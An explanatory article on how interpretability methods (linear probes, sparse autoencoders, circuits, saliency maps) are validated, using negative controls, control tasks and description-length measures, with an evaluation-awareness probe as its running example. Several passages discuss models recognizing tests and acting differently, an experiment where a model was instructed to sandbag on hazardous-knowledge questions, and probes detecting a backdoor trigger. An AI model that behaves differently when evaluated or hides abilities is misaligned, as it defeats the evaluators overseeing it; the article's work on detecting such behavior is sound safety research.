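# How Interpretability and Probing Methods for AI Models Are Validated

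## What these methods claim and what validating them means

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model has learned and how it produces its outputs. Developers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but they do not choose the billions of numbers that encode what it learns. Interpretability methods turn some of those numbers, or the numbers a model computes as it runs, into understandable statements, such as "this model is treating the prompt as a test". Validation means finding out whether such a statement is true. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat any initial description of a model's parts as a hypothesis to be tested, and they regret that researchers in the field have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions.

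### The basic methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, that is often several thousand long. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it, so the activation at a late layer is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this running total, the residual stream, as the channel through which the model's components exchange information. An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and much interpretability research looks for meaningful directions in that space. Single numbers in the list are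 often hard to interpret because one of them may respond to several unrelated things.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labeled examples to predict a property from a model's activations. They have to choose the property beforehand. A linear probe, the simplest and most common kind, uses a single weighted sum of the activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary during the same training. Researchers or another language model then read the texts on which a dictionary entry is active and name the entry. An entry that seems to stand for one concept counts as a feature.

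A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behavior. One well-known circuit in small transformers continues repeated sequences, so a model given A B C A B predicts C. One component passes information about each token to the next position, and a later component uses that information to find which token followed B earlier.

Researchers test a proposal of this kind by interfering with the model as it runs. Ablation removes or overwrites part of an activation. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures the change in output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" to see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Patching finds the parts that carry the difference between the two prompts but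 misses what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. LatentQA, one such system, learns from triples of an activation, a question about it and an answer. A user can then supply a new activation and ask in English how the other model will respond.

### A probe for being tested

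Developers and governments judge models largely by testing them, but a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that if a model recognizes an evaluation and acts on that recognition, its behavior in the test may no longer indicate its behavior in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested.

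*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking a model a question such as "does this look like a test?" hints that it is one. So several groups have trained linear probes to detect when a model believes it is being tested. "Believes" here is shorthand for an internal state that separates tests from ordinary use and could shape what the model does.

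Such a probe takes an activation h, a list of n numbers, and computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The sigmoid function σ converts the weighted sum to a number p between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the prompt is a test. Each training prompt is labeled 1 if it is a test and 0 if it is ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used the opposite labels, which only reverses the signs of w and b. Her tests were questions from three standard benchmarks, and her ordinary prompts came from a collection of real chatbot conversations. She took the activation at the last token of each prompt.

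The label, then, records where a prompt came from. It does not record what the model believed, which nobody knows.

Another common way to get w, which requires no fitting, is to average the activations over one set of prompts and subtract the average over a contrasting set. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues' preferred probe contrasts "yes" and "no" answers to questions about whether the model is being evaluated. This method has no rule for wording the prompts, so probes with the same name can be built from quite different contrasts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies this gap.

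### Four claims, four kinds of evidence

If such a probe sorts new prompts well, a researcher might conclude that the property is readable from the activations, that the model uses it, that the explanation describes the mechanism, or that the method helps with a real task. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and for all of them the evaluation should match the claimed contribution, as *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) states.

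Readability is the most modest claim. It is tested by comparing a probe with cruder methods on prompts that weren't used in training. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.3-70B, Nguyen and colleagues' probe reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for a count of special characters. Something in the activations therefore separates the two kinds of prompt, but the probe's name is a further claim about what that something is. One probe trained in the standard way mostly detected layout. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary user requests in the layout of benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests.

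Even if a property is correctly named, the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this problem to the set-up. Researchers train the model first, then train the probe separately on its activations, and this second step ignores the model's own task. A high probe score shows that the activations correlate with the property. To show that the model uses the property, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

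Heidari and colleagues did both on the same direction, and the results look contradictory. Across six models, a prompt's probe score barely correlated with whether the model's response showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than a random direction's. (There was little variation to correlate, since all 1,000 prompts came from one benchmark and at least 93.9% of each model's responses received the lowest awareness rating.) Yet when they steered four models by adding the direction to their activations during generation, the rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering shows that adding the direction changes the output, but not that the model uses the direction in normal operation. Removing the direction tests that more directly, though a removal that changes nothing would not settle the question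 either, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

A claim about mechanism must also identify the cues in the prompt that matter, the components that write the direction into the residual stream, and the later components that read it and alter the response. A probe's weight vector contains none of this information, however accurate the probe is. Researchers usually test such a claim by checking that ablating the named components destroys the behavior and that overwriting all the others leaves it intact. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in behavior. They also stress that changing a behavior by intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying what produces it.

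Usefulness depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues tested their probe on a task that matters to evaluators, recovering abilities that a model hides. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. The probe direction had comfortably passed the readability test, but steering with it recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. A much simpler method, adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment, recovered 83%. Steering with SAE features recovered at most 25%, and a feature for Japanese emoticons did nearly as well as the best of them.

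The claims are ordered, but one does not necessarily imply another. A detector can be useful even when nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Barez and colleagues cite linear probes that separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99 in a model trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. They accept this as a sound use of probing because the goal was detection.

### Faithful and plausible

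In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people. A system trained on justifications written by people will produce plausible justifications, but these may not match anything the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, would assume the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

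Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. A person who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect what the model relied on.

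Researchers can make the same mistake with the evaluation-awareness probe. A researcher might list the prompts with the most test-like scores, find exam questions, and take this as evidence that the probe works, but a detector of multiple-choice layout would produce much the same list. Nguyen and colleagues inspected the prompts with extreme scores and noticed that those classified as tests often contained more structured or formatted elements, and that the probe could give test-like scores to mathematics questions from real users. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt recommend turning such impressions into hypotheses that could fail. For this probe, one such hypothesis is that changing the layout of an ordinary request will not change its classification, and Devbunova's rewrites refuted it.

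Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so there will always be inputs on which it does not match the model's reasoning. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### Three levels of evaluation

A 2017 scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim still shapes the field's vocabulary. It sorts evaluations by how close they are to actual use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook, gives the example of radiologists testing software that marks fractures on X-rays. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task. For example, laypeople might choose the better of two explanations or use an explanation to predict the model's output. Functionally grounded evaluation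 involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered formal proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had supported them, but also accepted them for methods that were not yet mature. The figures for evaluation-awareness probes are formal proxies. An AUROC of 0.816 does not measure whether a safety evaluator makes better decisions with the probe than without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme also lacks a separate level for faithfulness, since it grades explanations mainly by what they do for people. The 2026 framework by Barez and colleagues focuses more on the model. Four of its five dimensions are attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity, and only the fifth covers whether people can understand and use the result.

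### No answer key

Interpretability methods are harder to check than image classifiers. People can label the images to check a classifier, but nobody has a correct account of what happens inside a large model to compare a method's results with. Researchers can set a toy network's weights by hand so that they know which algorithm it runs, but a method that succeeds on that network may still fail on a model with billions of weights learned in training.

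Researchers have no known answers to check the evaluation-awareness probe against, so they use substitutes, each of which is flawed. Labeling prompts by origin confounds their purpose with their layout. The model's own remarks about being tested are too rare to serve as labels, and asking for them reveals the test. Behavior is also unreliable, since a model could recognize a test and respond exactly as it would have anyway. Other methods have similar problems. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task and model.

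## Testing a method where there is nothing to find

Even without an answer key, researchers can build cases where they know there is nothing to find. They can replace a network's weights with random numbers, which erases whatever it learned in training, or shuffle the labels so they no longer relate to the inputs. They then run the whole method as usual, as a negative control. If the method still returns a finding, the same finding on the real model is weak evidence about what that model learned.

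### A dead salmon and a random language model

A famous negative control comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for activity related to the task. The team reported "several active voxels" in the salmon's brain cavity, as quoted in Discover Magazine.

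The cause was the number of tests. A voxel with no real signal passes a significance threshold of 0.001 one time in a thousand, so 130,000 such voxels should produce about 130 false positives. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers 0.05 to about 0.0000004. Bennett said in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that the poster was meant to win over the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics.

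Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran an AI counterpart using BERT, an early transformer, with all its weights set to random values. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each layer, they found the main directions along which these averages varied, then tested whether a sentence's position along each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. The correlation was significant at the 0.05 level for various combinations of layer and direction. The team deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect these correlations to survive such a correction.

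A simple probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment with some success on sentences it had not seen. Such a result can be harder to dismiss as a fluke. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent list of numbers, and words such as "awful" predict a bad review. A probe can pick up that information even though training did not put it there. Researchers therefore need to guard against both mistaking chance for a signal and crediting the model with something that was already in its input.

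### Control tasks for probes

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on activations from the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A high score could mean that ELMo represents the word's grammatical role in the sentence, or that the probe identified the word and memorized its usual tag.

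The control task measures how well the probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang randomly drew one of the 45 tags for each distinct word, with common tags more likely to come up, as in the real data, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "run" drew tag 17, it had tag 17 both as a noun and as a verb. These tags contain no grammatical information, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. It has to guess for words missing from the training data.

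Shuffling the tags separately for each occurrence would have worked less well for this purpose, because no probe could predict such tags on new text, however good it was at memorizing.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which first compute a set of intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and can therefore learn more complicated rules. These are their results on ELMo's first layer, in percent:

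| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the multilayer probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one, but it also learned nearly 93% of an arbitrary tag assignment. Its advantage may therefore reflect its own capacity rather than anything about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Low selectivity means that a probe could have memorized the real tags, but does not prove that it did.

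Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy alone would suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang also tested a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors but processed them with random weights. The probe was almost as accurate on this version as on the trained second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6. They infer that probes on the second layer rely less on recognizing words and more on something the model learned about context.

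The size of the gap depends on how hard the control is. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. The control randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Three rules are probably easier to memorize than 45 tags, so comparing selectivity between tasks is not very informative.

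### Saliency maps from a random network

Saliency maps are heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the class score. Guided Backprop calculates nearly the same thing but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps look cleaner.

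In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network learned. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, in 17 steps from the output layer down to the input, and redrew the maps after each step. The gradient maps changed, as did the maps from GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the last convolutional layer. The Guided Backprop maps did not change, even when every weight in the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together, failed the test in the same way.

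Another test used small networks trained on images of digits and clothes with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The Guided Backprop maps changed this time, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model. Its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. People expect the evidence for the answer "bird" to be where the bird is, so an outline of the bird can convince them even if the map doesn't show what the model relied on.

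Some methods passed or failed depending on the measure. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over scaled versions of the image and multiplies the result by the pixel values. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network, its maps still showed the bird and remained similar to the originals by a rank correlation that ignored the signs of the values. When the researchers kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

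### Sparse autoencoders with nothing to learn

An SAE dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, too many to inspect by eye, so researchers often have a language model describe the entries and score the descriptions automatically. To score a description, they give it to a language model along with further passages, and the model judges which passages activate the entry. If its judgments are accurate, the entry counts as interpretable.

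In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random copy: the model before training, a copy with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a similar copy that kept the trained word vectors. They then scored 100 entries from each SAE. For the largest model, the results for trained and random versions overlapped. The smallest random models scored relatively low, so the score was somewhat informative at that size.

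A further control replaced each word's usual vector with fresh random noise at every occurrence, and the scores fell to about chance. Scores above chance therefore require words to have consistent vectors, but they do not require a trained network.

Many entries from the random networks were simply word detectors. One, from layer 24 of a random copy of the largest model, responded to the word "tasks" in each of its top three passages. The automatic description called it a group of nouns about tasks, responsibilities and jobs, which sounds like a concept. Heap and colleagues measured how specific the entries were with the entropy

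H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of an entry's total activation that falls on token t. H is zero if a single token accounts for everything and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in the random ones it tended to stay low. Only the trained models produced entries that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average score misses this difference, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

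Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made part of the SAE random. An SAE's encoder determines which entries are active and how strongly, and its decoder stores the direction for each entry. One version had a fixed random decoder, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The team trained all three versions, along with normal SAEs, on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

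The baselines' main scores were close to those of a normal SAE. They scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a single entry that predicts a given concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact about a subject without changing others.

The soft-frozen version accounts for the closest matches in editing and reconstruction, but it is much less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn about 37 degrees from its starting position, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target it was at first unrelated to. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder also trained freely. Fully frozen versions did clearly worse. One type of normal SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for its soft-frozen counterpart and 58% or 60%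 when the decoder or the encoder was completely frozen. On editing, the frozen versions of another type scored around 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal SAE.

The result for single-entry prediction is more damaging. In one comparison, an SAE with a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the normal SAE, and one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of entries, some will match any concept by chance. Testing many voxels caused the same problem in the salmon scan.

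Good reconstruction is not sufficient evidence either. The same team generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. (Whether SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks, which they often do not, is a separate question.)

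### A significance test against random networks

Researchers often judge such comparisons by looking at curves. Méloux and colleagues propose a formal test that works for any method with a measurable result T, such as a probe's accuracy. They run the method on the real network, then run all of it again on B randomized copies, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomized copies with T at least as high as the real network's) / (B + 1).

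If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The 1 added to both numbers counts the real network alongside the B random copies. If training had made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to finish at any rank among these B + 1 networks, so the test keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold for any B. However, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 random copies and 0.0099 for 100.

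As in the salmon study, running many tests requires a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who tests twelve layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random copies.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test with B = 100 to three probing results. The first was film-review sentiment in BERT, this time with the trained model and 1,000 sentences. Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the trained model's advantage over the random copies rose in the later layers, and a larger or better-designed experiment might confirm it. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

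In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, so the test measured what the later layers add to them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by the final layers, probes on the trained model explained far more of the variance than probes on the random copies. A researcher who compared the probes with guessing instead would have attributed all of the location information to the model's layers, although much of it was already in the word vectors.

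Researchers therefore have to choose what to randomize, which determines what they are testing. They can randomize everything, a single block of layers or only the labels, or use a partly trained version of the model. Méloux and colleagues ask them to report which they chose. Several of these options need no retraining and take little extra work.

### When the control misleads

Two reasonable controls can rank the same probes in opposite orders. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) replaced the usual external classifier with a prompt. It gave GPT-2 a sentence and a word from it, and trained a prefix, a set of artificial tokens placed before the text, to make the model itself output the word's part of speech. GPT-2's weights did not change. The prompt-based probe scored 94.28% on the real task and 74.48% on Hewitt and Liang's kind of control task, for a selectivity of 19.80.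 Selectivity was 24.43 for a multilayer probe and 40.81 for a linear probe, so the prompt was the worst of the three by this measure.

On a GPT-2 with random weights, the prompt looked best because it scored 13.14% on the real task, barely above the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag. The multilayer and linear probes scored 47.89% and 38.84%. Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random model. The prompt's accuracy fell to 7.66%, from 74.48% on the trained model, and the other two probes also lost accuracy. The score on a control task therefore depends both on the probe and on how easily it can recognize words from the model's activations, which training makes easier.

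An external probe still works when the model is random, but a prompt works through the model's own layers. Randomizing the weights therefore removes the information and also stops the prompt from working properly. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that noise in a random model may prevent the prefix from learning the task. This makes it too early to conclude that prompting is the better method.

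Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the saliency tests because of the task it is tested on. In the standard set of handwritten digits, for example, each image contains one digit on an empty background. A map from a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map from a random network may well do so too, since there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps then look alike, and the method fails the test even if it is sound.

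Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct saliency map differs from the one a random network would produce. In one task, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed, because its maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its maps for a random network highlighted both objects.

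Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the procedure and to the way it measures change. One common measure of similarity between two maps contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor becomes very small. The test reads this as a large change, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

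Their other objection is that randomizing from the output down leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of plain grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. A faithful map should therefore leave the grass blank before and after randomization, so part of the map should stay the same. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images and checked whether the classifier's output changed most where each map put the most weight. Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient on this test, although the randomization test had ranked the gradient higher.

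The point about early layers cannot fully explain why Guided Backprop failed, because its maps did not change even after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the entire network. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation covers that case too. A failed test is best read as a failure of the method on that task and by that measure, and as a reason to try a task where the right answer would visibly change.

Passing this kind of test shows that the result depends on whatever the researchers randomized, but not that the method describes this dependence correctly. Several incompatible explanations may all pass. On Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, the gradient and Guided Backprop both passed, which gave no reason to prefer either. The evaluation-awareness probe that mostly detected layout would probably have passed too. If Devbunova had trained it on shuffled labels, its accuracy on new prompts would have dropped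 to chance, as a working probe's would.

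## Whether a probe measures the property it is named after

Controls that use random networks or shuffled labels cannot show which property a probe tracks, because a probe can learn any pattern that separates the two sets of examples it is trained on. The evaluation-awareness probe mostly learned layout, and other probes may learn topic.

The probe's own capacity can also account for part of its accuracy. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained a small multilayer probe that identified the correct part of speech for 96% of words. A probe of the same design reached 63% on a control task with random tags.

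### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a finished probe does. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also measure how much effort it takes to get there. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives each label a probability p, the labels cost

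L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits.

If the probe gives a label a probability of 0.5, that label takes one bit to encode, and at 0.99 it takes about 0.014 bits. Without the activations, and with 45 possible tags treated as equally likely, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, however, so the full code has to pay for the probe too. The variational code does this directly:

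L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution Alice gets by training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the length of the code needed to describe β to someone who knows only α. It is small if the probe needs few weights and those weights can be imprecise. The second term is the expected length of the code for the labels under β.

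The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ pⱼ(labels in block j + 1 | their activations),

where pⱼ is the probe trained on the first j blocks. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. A probe that predicts well after a few examples gives a short code.

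A shorter code therefore means that a simple or quickly learned rule connects the activations to the labels. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are their accuracies and variational code lengths, in kilobits:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
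|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 64% longer. On the first layer, accuracy differed by 5.6 points between the two sets of tags, while code length differed more than fivefold. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. On the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

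Code length also depended less than accuracy did on arbitrary choices in probe design. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. In eight of them, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code was never shorter for the random tags.

Code length was less decisive for comparing the trained ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. The trained network usually gave the shorter code, but results were mixed on coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter for the random copy (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65).

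Description-length probes remain in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They guard against a probe that computes the property itself instead of reading it from the model's representations, but not against one that relies on a cue in the data, such as layout. A probe that only detects multiple-choice questions would also have a short code, because their layout is simple enough to learn from a few prompts.

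### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question why anyone should want a limited probe in the first place. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and an activation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. On average, no probe can encode the labels in fewer than H(T | R) bits each. Subtracting a probe's actual cost from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalize memorization, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

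The same reasoning undermines probing itself, as they point out. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. It doesn't destroy any either if every sentence produces distinct activations, because the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language, not about BERT. The same applies to evaluation awareness. Any network that gives each prompt distinct activations, even one with random weights, contains in this sense whatever an ideal reader could infer from the prompt about its purpose.

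To get a more useful number, Pimentel and colleagues measure what context adds. They replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word, an operation they write as c, and calculate the gain

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

In their estimates, BERT provided more information about parts of speech than ordinary word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9%. It provided more information about grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most about 12%. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later found that this kind of control is equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's random labels as long as the control is randomized, so the disagreement is mostly about what probes should measure.

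Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers study how easily a property can be extracted, which they do not define. Voita and Titov's code length is one possible definition, since it adds the cost of the probe to the cost of the labels. Ease of extraction seems the more relevant quantity for interpretability, because a model's later layers also have only limited computation with which to extract a property. (Whether they do extract it is a separate question.)

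### Breaking the suspected cue

When two properties always occur together in the data, researchers have to change the data, not just the probe or the score, to tell which property the probe detects. For the evaluation-awareness probe, they would need both tests and ordinary requests, each in an exam layout and a chat layout. A probe that detects purpose should distinguish tests from ordinary requests in either layout, while a probe that detects layout will distinguish only exam layouts from chat layouts. Devbunova's rewritten requests supplied one of the two unusual combinations, ordinary requests in an exam layout.

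Such a test covers only the cues that somebody thought of. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) addresses this problem for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the questions later used to test it. A contamination probe compares activations on suspect questions with activations on reference questions that the model has not seen. Braun requires that no cue in the text separate the two sets, so that someone who reads only the text cannot guess better than chance which set a question came from.

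The only exact way to make the questions a model trained on comparable to those it didn't is to split the questions at random before training and keep one half out of the training data. Otherwise, researchers can commission a new set that matches the old one. The mathematics benchmark GSM1k, for example, matches an older benchmark on how many people solve each problem, how many steps it takes and how large the answer is. Researchers can also use text that the developers held back from the same training corpus.

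Many evaluations of contamination probes compare text from before and after a model's training cutoff, so the two sets also differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun cites work by Das and colleagues in which a classifier separated such sets well without access to the model. An earlier contamination probe, by Liu and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.698 on a split of this kind. It scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, where the two sets did not differ in date.

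### A rival that sees only the surface

If the sets do not match perfectly, researchers can train a second classifier on the surface differences alone and count only the probe's improvement over it. Braun calls for making this second classifier as strong as those differences allow. Without this comparison, researchers may mistake differences in vocabulary for evidence of memory.

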